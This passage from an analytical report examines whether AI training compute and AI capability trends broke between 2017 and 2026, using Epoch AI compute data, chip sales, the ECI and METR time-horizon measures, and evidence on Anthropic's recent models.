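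Much of the dispute depends on two 2017 systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which were unusual because most of their compute went into simulating games. They came at the end of the data used in 2018, which made the trend look steeper. In later data they come near the start of the recent period, so they make growth since then look slower.

Epoch AI measured this effect in May 2024, with about three times as many compute estimates as in 2022. It looked at "frontier" models, those among the ten largest when they came out. When it fitted a trend with a bend in January 2018, growth after the bend was 3.3 times a year with the two AlphaGo systems included and 4.2 times without them.

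Whether the trend bent also depended on which models were selected. The Bayesian information criterion favoured a single straight line on the logarithmic scale for all notable models, but strongly favoured a slowdown around 2018 for frontier models, even without the AlphaGo systems. However, the bent line reduced the average squared error on models left out of the fit only from 0.53 to 0.51. The criterion probably overstates the evidence for a slowdown, because it assumes independent observations, while a model's place in a running top ten depends on the models already there.

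Language models can also give a false impression of the overall trend. The compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024, but many of them started small and were catching up with the rest of AI. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed to about fivefold a year once they caught up in 2020.

Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew four to five times a year, and checked that extrapolating from GPT-3 at this rate came close to the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The test was easy to pass, because Epoch had estimated the rate from data that included both models. Data from before GPT-3 alone would have given a growth rate of anywhere from 3.2 to 6.9 times a year, depending on the choice of models. Those rates forecast between 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Gemini Ultra. Epoch's estimate of the actual figure, 5 × 10²⁵, falls inside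 that range, but the range is so wide that many trend breaks would have fallen inside it too.

### Where growth stands in 2026

The main series are now growing at very different rates:

| Series | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| OpenAI's total computing power, 2023–2025 | 4× |
| All AI chips sold so far, by computing power, in 2025 | 3× |
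| AI chips sold each quarter, by computing power, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 1.7× |

The first and fourth figures come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, and the others from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The figures are consistent. If spending grows 1.7-fold and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power, the amount purchased grows 2.5-fold. OpenAI's computing power can grow faster than the world's because OpenAI is taking a larger share of the total. Training runs can grow faster still, partly because companies run them for longer.

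The fivefold figure is the least certain guide to the present. In May 2026, Epoch AI acknowledged that it had limited data after early 2025 on closed models, which their developers don't release for download. For example, it describes its estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as "speculative" and based it largely on comparisons with other models. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. This implies average growth of 4.3 times a year since GPT-3. If nobody had trained a larger model by the end of 2026, the average would fall to 3.1. But a company could easily have trained one without publishing the figure, so a slowdown in this series could go unnoticed for a long time.

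Chip sales are easier to track because sellers publish quarterly accounts. The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's success, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. The 2023 surge looks more like a one-time jump than a lasting increase in the growth rate. A forecaster who assumed the 2023 growth rate would last two more years would have predicted a 36-fold increase in the computing power sold each quarter over that period, but the actual increase was about sixfold.

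Growth may since have slowed further. Epoch AI found some evidence of this in October 2026, but it was not statistically significant. Any slowdown could reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the quarter that ended in July. The total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled between the second and third quarters, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. When a few products account for most sales, a single launch can change the total enough to look like a break in the trend.

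### Did training runs slow down around GPT-4.5 and GPT-5?

OpenAI had used about 100 times as much training compute for each new whole-numbered version of GPT as for the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁷ operations to train, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than it had used for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Some commentators concluded that companies could no longer improve models by making them larger.

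There was a reasonable case that growth had slowed. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Growth of fivefold a year would have meant a 56-fold increase over that period.

The largest runs, however, did not slow nearly as much as the runs behind the best models. Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, or about fourfold growth a year, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% range of four to six for the long-run trend. This comparison is weak evidence, because the error range for GPT-4's compute alone would allow anything from no growth to 17-fold growth a year. The longer comparison with GPT-3, for which OpenAI published the size and the amount of data, is more reliable and gives a similar growth rate.

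The best models needed less compute than expected because developers changed how they trained them. During pre-training, a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then improve it in post-training, which for reasoning models includes reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeds. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. In 2024 they found that more post-training could replace a lot of pre-training. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could give similar performance.

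This changes the shape of the training compute series. Suppose pre-training stays at 100 units of compute, while post-training starts at 1 unit and grows tenfold every four months, which is one estimate of its recent pace. Total training compute is 101 units at first, 110 after four months and 200 after eight. An observer would see almost no growth and then a sudden acceleration, even though post-training grew at the same rate throughout. Once the two stages are about equal, growth that fast cannot continue for long, because developers soon run out of chips.

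The final training run also uses only part of a company's computing power. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development, which includes experiments, rose from roughly $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Companies also need computing power for inference, which means running their models for customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing power rose about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. In 2025 the company divided it about evenly between research and inference, after giving research a larger share the year before. If research had two-thirds in 2024, its computing power tripled the next year, while computing power for inference grew sixfold.

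GPT-5's smaller final training run therefore broke the pattern of earlier GPT models, although OpenAI's use of computing power stayed on trend. Epoch AI treated the break as temporary and predicted that OpenAI would use more compute for GPT-6 than for GPT-4.5. A single large GPT-6 run would fit that prediction, but it would take several models to show that growth had returned to its old rate.

The definition of training compute is now harder to apply. A developer may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to write that data. If analysts leave that compute out, they can record a slowdown when developers have only moved compute from one model to another.

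### Did DeepSeek break the demand for chips?

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion. DeepSeek had said that training V3 cost just $5.6 million, and investors feared that companies would need far fewer chips than they had planned to buy.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Many people compared it with the billions that American companies were spending, but a fairer comparison is with the final run of a similar American model. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's comments suggest that it spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a month after R1. DeepSeek's run was still several times cheaper, but not hundreds of times cheaper.

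Greater efficiency also does not have to reduce the demand for chips. Suppose a new method cuts the computing needed for each answer by a factor of *e*, and the price of an answer falls by the same factor. If ε is the price elasticity of demand, taken as a positive number, total computing changes by a factor of

$$e^{\,\varepsilon - 1}$$

If efficiency doubles and the elasticity of demand is 1.5, customers ask for 2.8 times as many answers and total computing rises by 41%. If the elasticity is 0.5, total computing falls by 29%. Investors who sold their shares may have expected total computing to fall, or they may have expected Nvidia's profit margins to fall, which could happen without any drop in the number of chips.

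The first useful evidence came within two weeks of the fall, when Alphabet announced that it would invest about $75 billion in 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above the previous year. These were only plans, but Epoch AI later found that the largest cloud companies' capital spending did rise in 2025, by about 70%, and that the computing power added worldwide was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024.

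The slowdown that investors feared had not appeared a year later. The data cannot show how much DeepSeek itself raised or lowered demand, because companies were also buying chips for reasoning models and agents. But any reduction was too small to change the trend in the total.

### What would limit growth, and where would it show first?

One limit on this growth is how long a training run can last. Epoch AI estimates that training times for the largest language models have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, companies will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Companies could avoid this slowdown by adding chips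 faster.

According to Epoch AI, the main constraints on AI chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Manufacturers had enough processors, so more of them would not have produced many more finished chips. A forecaster should therefore watch orders and factory capacity for the scarcest component.

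Power and construction add another delay. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so most of the capacity that can open in 2027 was already under construction, or at least planned, in 2025. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and the company expected a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027.

Money may be the hardest limit to get around. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world total. For that total to quadruple every year, spending would have to rise 2.7-fold annually, even if each dollar bought 49% more computing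 power each year. Spending would go from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $7 trillion in 2029, or almost 7% of today's world output.

Capital spending is already straining company finances. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies can borrow the difference, but their spending then depends on lenders' confidence as well as their own.

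Epoch AI has also published a more optimistic report, *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned. It examined the possible bottlenecks and concluded that companies could probably overcome each of them through 2030, according to Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026). The two views differ less than they seem to, because the largest training runs could keep growing for some years after growth in total computing power had begun to slow. Each run uses only a small part of the world's chips.

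For the same reason, the size of the largest run is a poor early warning. A financial limit would probably appear first in companies' spending plans, though rising memory prices could keep those plans growing while the number of chips stagnated. Chip sales measured in computing power avoid that problem and react sooner than the total stock of computing power. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026 after the stock had tripled in 2025, the stock would still grow by about 2.7-fold. The slowdown would show up later in new training runs, and later still in outside estimates of them.

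Construction sites can give an even earlier warning of a slowdown in the largest data centres. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest known site in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. At that pace, the record would reach about 6 million in January 2028, but the largest project Epoch AI lists for then, Meta's Hyperion, should have only 3.7 million. Another company could still build a larger site or link several smaller ones into one system, but a single site large enough to keep up with the trend would probably have to be under construction already.

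## Did AI capabilities break trend in 2024?

AI systems probably started improving faster in 2024. Computing power is only an input, so this could happen without a change in the compute trend. The growth rate rose on the two best-known measures of AI capability and roughly doubled on one of them. The evidence is strongest for programming and mathematics, and estimates of when and how the speed-up happened have changed.

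### How the two scales work

A single benchmark rarely covers enough years to show a change in trend. Early models score almost zero on a hard test, and a few years later the best ones get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore joins many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Write *C* for a model's capability, *D* for a benchmark's difficulty and *α* for how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The expected score is

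$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. An algorithm looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best reproduce all the known scores, which in the paper were 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both. The calculation does not use release dates, so it does not assume steady progress.

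The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Growth of 10 points a year means the best models improve each year by half the difference between those two.

METR's time horizon uses human working time instead. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks that took from a second to many hours, and had each model attempt each task about eight times. For each model they then fitted a curve

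$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons, plotted by model release date, and found a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. An unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's time horizon, so they trust the slope more than any one model's time horizon.

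The ECI and METR's time horizon agree fairly well. In a test on models left out of the fit, capability on the ECI's scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Ho and colleagues' formula implies that a gain of 8 ECI points multiplies the time horizon by about 3.5, and a gain of 15 points by about 10. A linear rise in the ECI over time therefore corresponds to a constant doubling time for METR's time horizon.

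### A bend in April 2024

Epoch AI first looked for a break using models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted a single straight line, and a line that could bend once, to the 17 models that had set a new ECI record. The bend fitted best at 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Resampling the data gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speedup and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

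The October date roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. But the bend in the ECI came five months earlier.

The statistical evidence for the bend was moderate. Epoch AI counted the date of the bend as a parameter, and the Bayesian information criterion still favoured the bent line, as it did in about 80% of the resampled data sets. But as we saw earlier, this criterion accepts breaks on fairly weak evidence when a series is short. Epoch's figures imply an *F* statistic of about 9. In Andrews's table, the 5% threshold for this kind of search is between 8.7 and 9.7, so the result is borderline. The evidence may be weaker than this comparison suggests, because the table is for long series without a trend, and successive records are not independent, since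 each has to beat the last.

Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, using a similar method and much of the same data. They estimated that growth sped up by a factor of 1.95, just short of their alarm threshold of two. When they tested the method on simulated data with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none.

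Even if the method never missed a real doubling, an alarm would multiply the odds of a break by only about 2.6. A forecaster who had put the chance of a break at 20% would raise it to about 40%. Ho and colleagues sensibly recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

### Which curve would have forecast best?

A flexible curve can fit old data well and still forecast badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, therefore tested how well different curves would have predicted models that came later. It used four measures:

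- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- a mathematics index built from several tests
- an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools

The eight candidate curves included a single straight line, a line that could bend once if the data justified it, and separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five accelerated smoothly. The most extreme of these was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

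For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions missed later models' scores. It then added one more model, refitted the curves and repeated this until the data ran out. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on their errors over the next six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in the days between records so that a burst of new releases would not look like faster progress.

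Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several of the smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data could not show whether progress had settled at a new steady rate or was still speeding up.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their recent training at such restricted tasks. The benchmark also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress in other fields, such as writing or legal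 advice, may have sped up less or not at all.

This is stronger evidence than the first analysis, because it tests the curves on data that were not used to fit them. But the ECI forecasts covered less than two years, enough for only three non-overlapping six-month periods. The winning approach also benefited from hindsight. In the summer of 2024, a forecaster could not have fitted a line to reasoning models, because none had been released.

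### Why did the date move?

Epoch AI updated its estimate in September 2026. The record ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, while the best non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. Epoch AI moved its preferred date for the break from April to September 2024. It also now described the break as a jump from one line to a steeper one, rather than a bend in a single line.

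The choice of curve can explain much of the difference in dates. In the September 2026 figures, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for other models, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. The two lines would cross in February 2024 if extended backwards. The first analysis required its two lines to meet, so it could not show a jump. If there was a jump in September 2024, forcing the lines to meet would make the break appear several months earlier.

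Progress also seems to have sped up before reasoning models arrived. In Epoch AI's data, the best non-reasoning score rose by 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points over the next twelve months. The average of 6 points a year doesn't show this change. GPT-4's score is uncertain by about 5 points, so measurement error may partly explain the flat first year. Still, the pattern suggests that reasoning models don't account for all of the acceleration.

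Epoch AI warns that the split is not clean. Within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, giving models more computing power for each answer, and training them to write out their reasoning. Some models without the "reasoning" label may have benefited from some of these changes.

### When could a forecaster have noticed?

METR's researchers found the faster trend first. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in late September 2025, METR researcher David Rein recalls that a colleague drew the first graph in December 2024. That graph, which probably used only that year's models, showed time horizons doubling every four months. The team then added older models and got a doubling time of seven months.

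Kwa and colleagues reported in March 2025 that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. Both o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were above the long-run trend line. The gap persisted when the researchers changed details of the method, but they found it "difficult to distinguish from noise". They had only six models from 2024 and early 2025, too few to give much weight to a separate trend.

The models released during the rest of 2025 provided a test. When the paper came out, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizon, at 56 minutes in the METR figures that Epoch AI collected. The table projects this figure forward at the two rates and compares the results with each later record that year, all in minutes.

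| Model | Released in 2025 | Forecast, doubling every 7 months | Forecast, doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April | 66 | 75 | 91 |
| Grok 4 | July | 87 | 121 | 110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August | 95 | 141 | 114 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 96 | 142 | 137 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November | 135 | 257 | 162 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 137 | 265 | 289 |

The seven-month forecast was too low all six times, while the four-month forecast was sometimes too low and sometimes too high. But both forecasts fell within METR's wide 95% intervals in every row, so no single model could have settled the question. For Claude Opus 4.5, the interval ran from 109 minutes to more than 20 hours. The seven-month forecast's six misses are also not independent, because all the forecasts start from the same estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the models attempted the same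 tasks.

By the time of the interview, Rein thought the four-month trend had been a much better predictor. He had "very low confidence" in this view, because 10 or 15 points are weak evidence for a bend in a trend line.

METR's revised task set of January 2026 made the recent trend look even steeper, shortening METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the range of estimates for the best models. But METR had human timings for only 5 of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of it.

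In March 2025, a forecaster therefore had reason to suspect a break. By that autumn, about a year after the first reasoning models, they had reason to give the four-month trend more weight than the seven-month one. Waiting for the ECI analyses would have delayed this shift until at least December.

### Could the scales themselves have caused the bend?

Neither scale has a natural unit like the barrel for oil. On a typical benchmark, the ECI's formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to one from 73% to 88%, but nobody knows whether the two rises take equal improvements in ability. A different formula could rank the models in the same order but stretch part of the scale, which would bend a straight trend line. Similarly, a time horizon that doubles steadily forms a straight line on a log scale but seems to keep accelerating when plotted in minutes.

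For this reason, the data cannot show that AI became more intelligent at twice the old rate in any absolute sense, but they can show that a forecast failed. When Ho and colleagues extrapolated the ECI trend from the start of September 2024, it slightly underestimated the following year's models. Every model that advanced the frontier after that date was a reasoning model. Whatever units the index used, a forecaster relying on the old trend would have expected lower scores on real tests. It is harder to tell whether models began to improve faster or reached a part of the scale that was easier to climb.

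Agreement between the measures would be more convincing if they were independent. They cover many of the same models, and the mathematics index shares some of its tests with the ECI. Benchmark designers also choose problems that suit the models available at the time, and developers train heavily on tasks that a computer can score. If either practice changed in 2024, several measures could have broken trend at the same time.

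METR's scale is less exposed to some of these problems. METR keeps most of its tasks private and bases their difficulty on how long they take humans, so an error in the ECI's difficulty estimates would not carry over. Kwa and colleagues also rated the tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar pace on messier and less messy ones. None of the tasks was as messy as writing a good research paper, so this does not show that progress sped up in ordinary jobs. But if developers' focus on programming caused the bend, models may still have improved faster at programming.

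Task length raises a more specific problem. METR's method assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this in October with results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They used a curve *f* that could bend:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - \beta f(\ln t)$$

Here *a* is a system's ability and *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their approach did better on all 12 accuracy measures than the METR-style method they compared it with when predicting results on new groups of tasks.

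The leading models crossed the flat stretch in 2024. In METR's original figures, Claude 3 Opus had a time horizon of 6 minutes in February and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of 30 minutes by October. Time horizons could therefore have risen quickly in those months without unusually fast progress in ability. If that explained the rise, growth should have slowed once models passed 30 minutes, but it did not slow in 2025.

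Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability scores without converting them to minutes. The rescaled scores were almost identical to the time horizons from the METR-style method. A system's ability score depends on its results across all the tasks, so one flat stretch has little effect on it. They did not test for a break in 2024, but a series so close to METR's would probably bend at about the same point.

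Errors in estimating how long tasks take can also change the measured growth rate. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, another set of software tasks, time horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They thought this was because the people who labelled SWE-bench had underestimated how long its easiest tasks take, which would make weak models look weaker and the trend steeper. The evidence for faster growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular doubling time.

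### Was it a one-time boost?

A real acceleration can still be temporary. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues suggested that developers had sped up progress by using reinforcement learning to train models for long sequences of actions. They thought this training was more likely to keep growth above its 2019–2024 rate than to give a one-time gain from easy improvements, after which growth would slow.

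The argument for a slowdown is that reinforcement learning used little computing power at first, so its early growth could not last. As the earlier example of post-training showed, developers can increase a small amount of computing power tenfold at little cost, but they can't keep doing so for long once it rivals the amount used for pre-training. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning used about 10% as much computing power as pre-training for o3 in April 2025, and between 10% and 100% for Grok 4 that July. If cheap increases in reinforcement learning were driving the faster progress, they should have been running out by late 2025 or 2026.

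The ECI showed no such slowdown by the middle of 2026. In Epoch AI's September figures, the record score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If growth had returned to the old rate after GPT-5, the record would have been about 155 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159 to 166.

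Shorter periods can be misleading. No model in Epoch's data released over the next two months beat Claude Fable 5, so by mid-August the record was two points below the trend line. That was still within the range Epoch expected, and a pause of this length is normal when records come from a few companies.

The low-base argument may still be right about reinforcement learning. The easy gains from reinforcement learning could have run out while something else, such as AI's growing contribution to AI research, kept progress fast. That contribution is central to the dispute over a second acceleration. To tell these explanations apart, forecasters would need to know how much computing power developers use for each kind of training, and few developers publish that.

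## Did AI capabilities accelerate again in 2025 and 2026?

Anthropic's models probably began to improve faster in late 2025, at roughly twice their earlier pace. The evidence for a second industry-wide acceleration is weaker, partly because other companies had already sped up in 2024. Test scores can show that the pace of improvement has changed, but finding out whether AI itself sped up the research requires evidence from inside the companies, and Anthropic has kept much of that secret.

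### One model above the line

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card, which reports on the model's tests, Anthropic introduced the AECI, its version of Epoch AI's index (ECI). The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models and benchmarks link the public data to the internal data, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

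Anthropic tested for an acceleration by fitting a line to its record-setting models on each side of a breakpoint and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. It tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. The table shows the lowest and highest ratios, with growth in AECI points a year.

| Breakpoint | Growth before | Growth after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86× |
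| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28× |

The earlier slope is almost the same in both rows, but the later slope differs greatly because it depends on three models in the first row and only two in the second. Mythos Preview came 134 days after Opus 4.5 and 61 days after Opus 4.6. If its score were two points too high, the later slope would be too steep by about 5 points a year over the longer period and about 12 over the shorter one. An error of that size was quite possible, because Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to measure the new model precisely.

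A single jump can produce the same spread of results. Suppose a model scores *J* points above a trend that rises by *g* points a year, and the analyst puts the breakpoint *T* years earlier. If nothing has changed except for the jump, the measured speedup is about

$$1 + \frac{J}{gT}$$

Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year. From these figures, the formula gives a speedup of 2.2 times for a breakpoint at Opus 4.5 and 3.6 times for one at Opus 4.6, close to what Anthropic measured. For a breakpoint a full year before Mythos Preview, it gives only 1.4 times. The measured speedup thus shrinks over time if the break was a level shift, whereas it stays about the same if the slope changed. In April there were no later models to check, and Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the new trend would continue.

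Anthropic also repeated its analysis for each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a trend break when it comes out. It concluded that the trend had bent upwards, but the size of the bend varied a lot with the data and method.

### Anthropic's first explanation

Anthropic did not think that AI had doubled its pace. In interviews, the people behind the advances it could identify said they had made them without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support in public, because the details would reveal its research. It also noted that earlier models had helped build Mythos Preview, so any help from Mythos Preview itself could appear only in later models.

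In the first weeks of internal use, some staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that it had mostly checked positive claims, so it could find exaggerated contributions but not overlooked ones.

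These arguments concern only the cause. If human researchers had found a better training method, the scores would still have risen faster than the old trend predicted.

### Opus 4.7 falls back on the old line

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored only 1.0 point above the old trend, well within the margin of error. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as a sign that Mythos Preview owed its lead to its larger size. Mythos Preview's price, about five times that of the Opus models, also suggested that it was a much bigger model.

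An increase in size would most naturally cause a level shift, because a company cannot make its models five times larger every few months. Opus 4.7 is on the old trend line, but that does not show that the jump was temporary, because Anthropic develops models of several sizes at once and a smaller model's result does not lower the record.

The next models did not settle whether the trend had steepened. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, described the model's research abilities as "on the expected trendline", which could mean either the old trend or a steeper one that began with Mythos Preview. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had scored 162.1 on the AECI, about level with Mythos 5 at 161.3. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had both been on the old trend line, so Opus 5 was the first Opus model above it. Anthropic did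 not interpret the result as a further change in slope, though it called the evidence inconclusive.

The high scores are harder to explain by size alone because Opus 5, a smaller model, caught up with the largest ones. Anthropic may have trained Opus 5 partly on the output of a Mythos model, which would give it some of the larger model's abilities.

### METR's assessment

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of its eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. The figures below are from Bot Mutiny. Each compares growth since October 2025 with the earlier rate. For its overall judgement, METR measures the earlier rate from March 2024.

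| Estimate | Speedup |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2× (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The main estimate implies that Anthropic made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in the past year. Its interval excludes a speedup of 1, meaning no change, but one reasonable analysis gave a speedup of only 1.1, so the choice of method adds some uncertainty that the interval leaves out. If METR chose October 2025 because the bend fitted best there, the interval is also too narrow, for the same reasons that a breakpoint found by searching the data is less convincing than one named in advance. Still, Anthropic had already suspected in April that there was a break near that date, so the models released since then provide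 a fairer test than Mythos Preview did.

METR relied on more than the AECI. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the internal data it saw, which included measures of pre-training and reinforcement learning, computing power for each, and forecasts of a future model's results. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Brinsa reports that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought a doubling likely.

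The conclusion is also narrower than some news coverage implied. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate measures ability on well-specified tasks, and METR says the link to broader usefulness is uncertain. Anthropic's models can already complete most of its benchmarks, so the newest scores depend on relatively few tests.

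### A jump and a smaller change in slope

If Mythos Preview had been only a one-time jump, the measured speedup should have fallen to about 1.5 or 1.6 by October 2026, depending on how the analyst fits the line. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher, but its interval starts at 1.5, so this comparison alone cannot rule out a one-time jump.

The strongest evidence against a pure jump comes from the unreleased models discussed earlier. Mowshowitz notes that including them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. A pure jump should have been lowering the estimate by then.

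A mixture of a jump and faster growth remains plausible. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fitted the scores quite well. The multiple was 1.69 if faster growth began only after ten weeks, to give staff time to learn to use the new model.

It will take a long time to decide between this mixture and METR's single steeper line. If the old rate was 15 points a year, the mixture predicts about 24 points a year from now on and METR's line about 29. After a year, the two forecasts would differ by only about 4 points, and the 95% interval for Opus 5 ran from 4 points below its score to 5 points above.

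METR's compute data also complicate the idea that Mythos Preview's size caused the jump. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. As dprkay points out, Mythos Preview may have been on the normal compute trend, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. If so, Opus 4.7 returned to the old capability trend because Anthropic trained it with relatively little compute, and its score would then be weak evidence of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving.

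### Did each company speed up only once?

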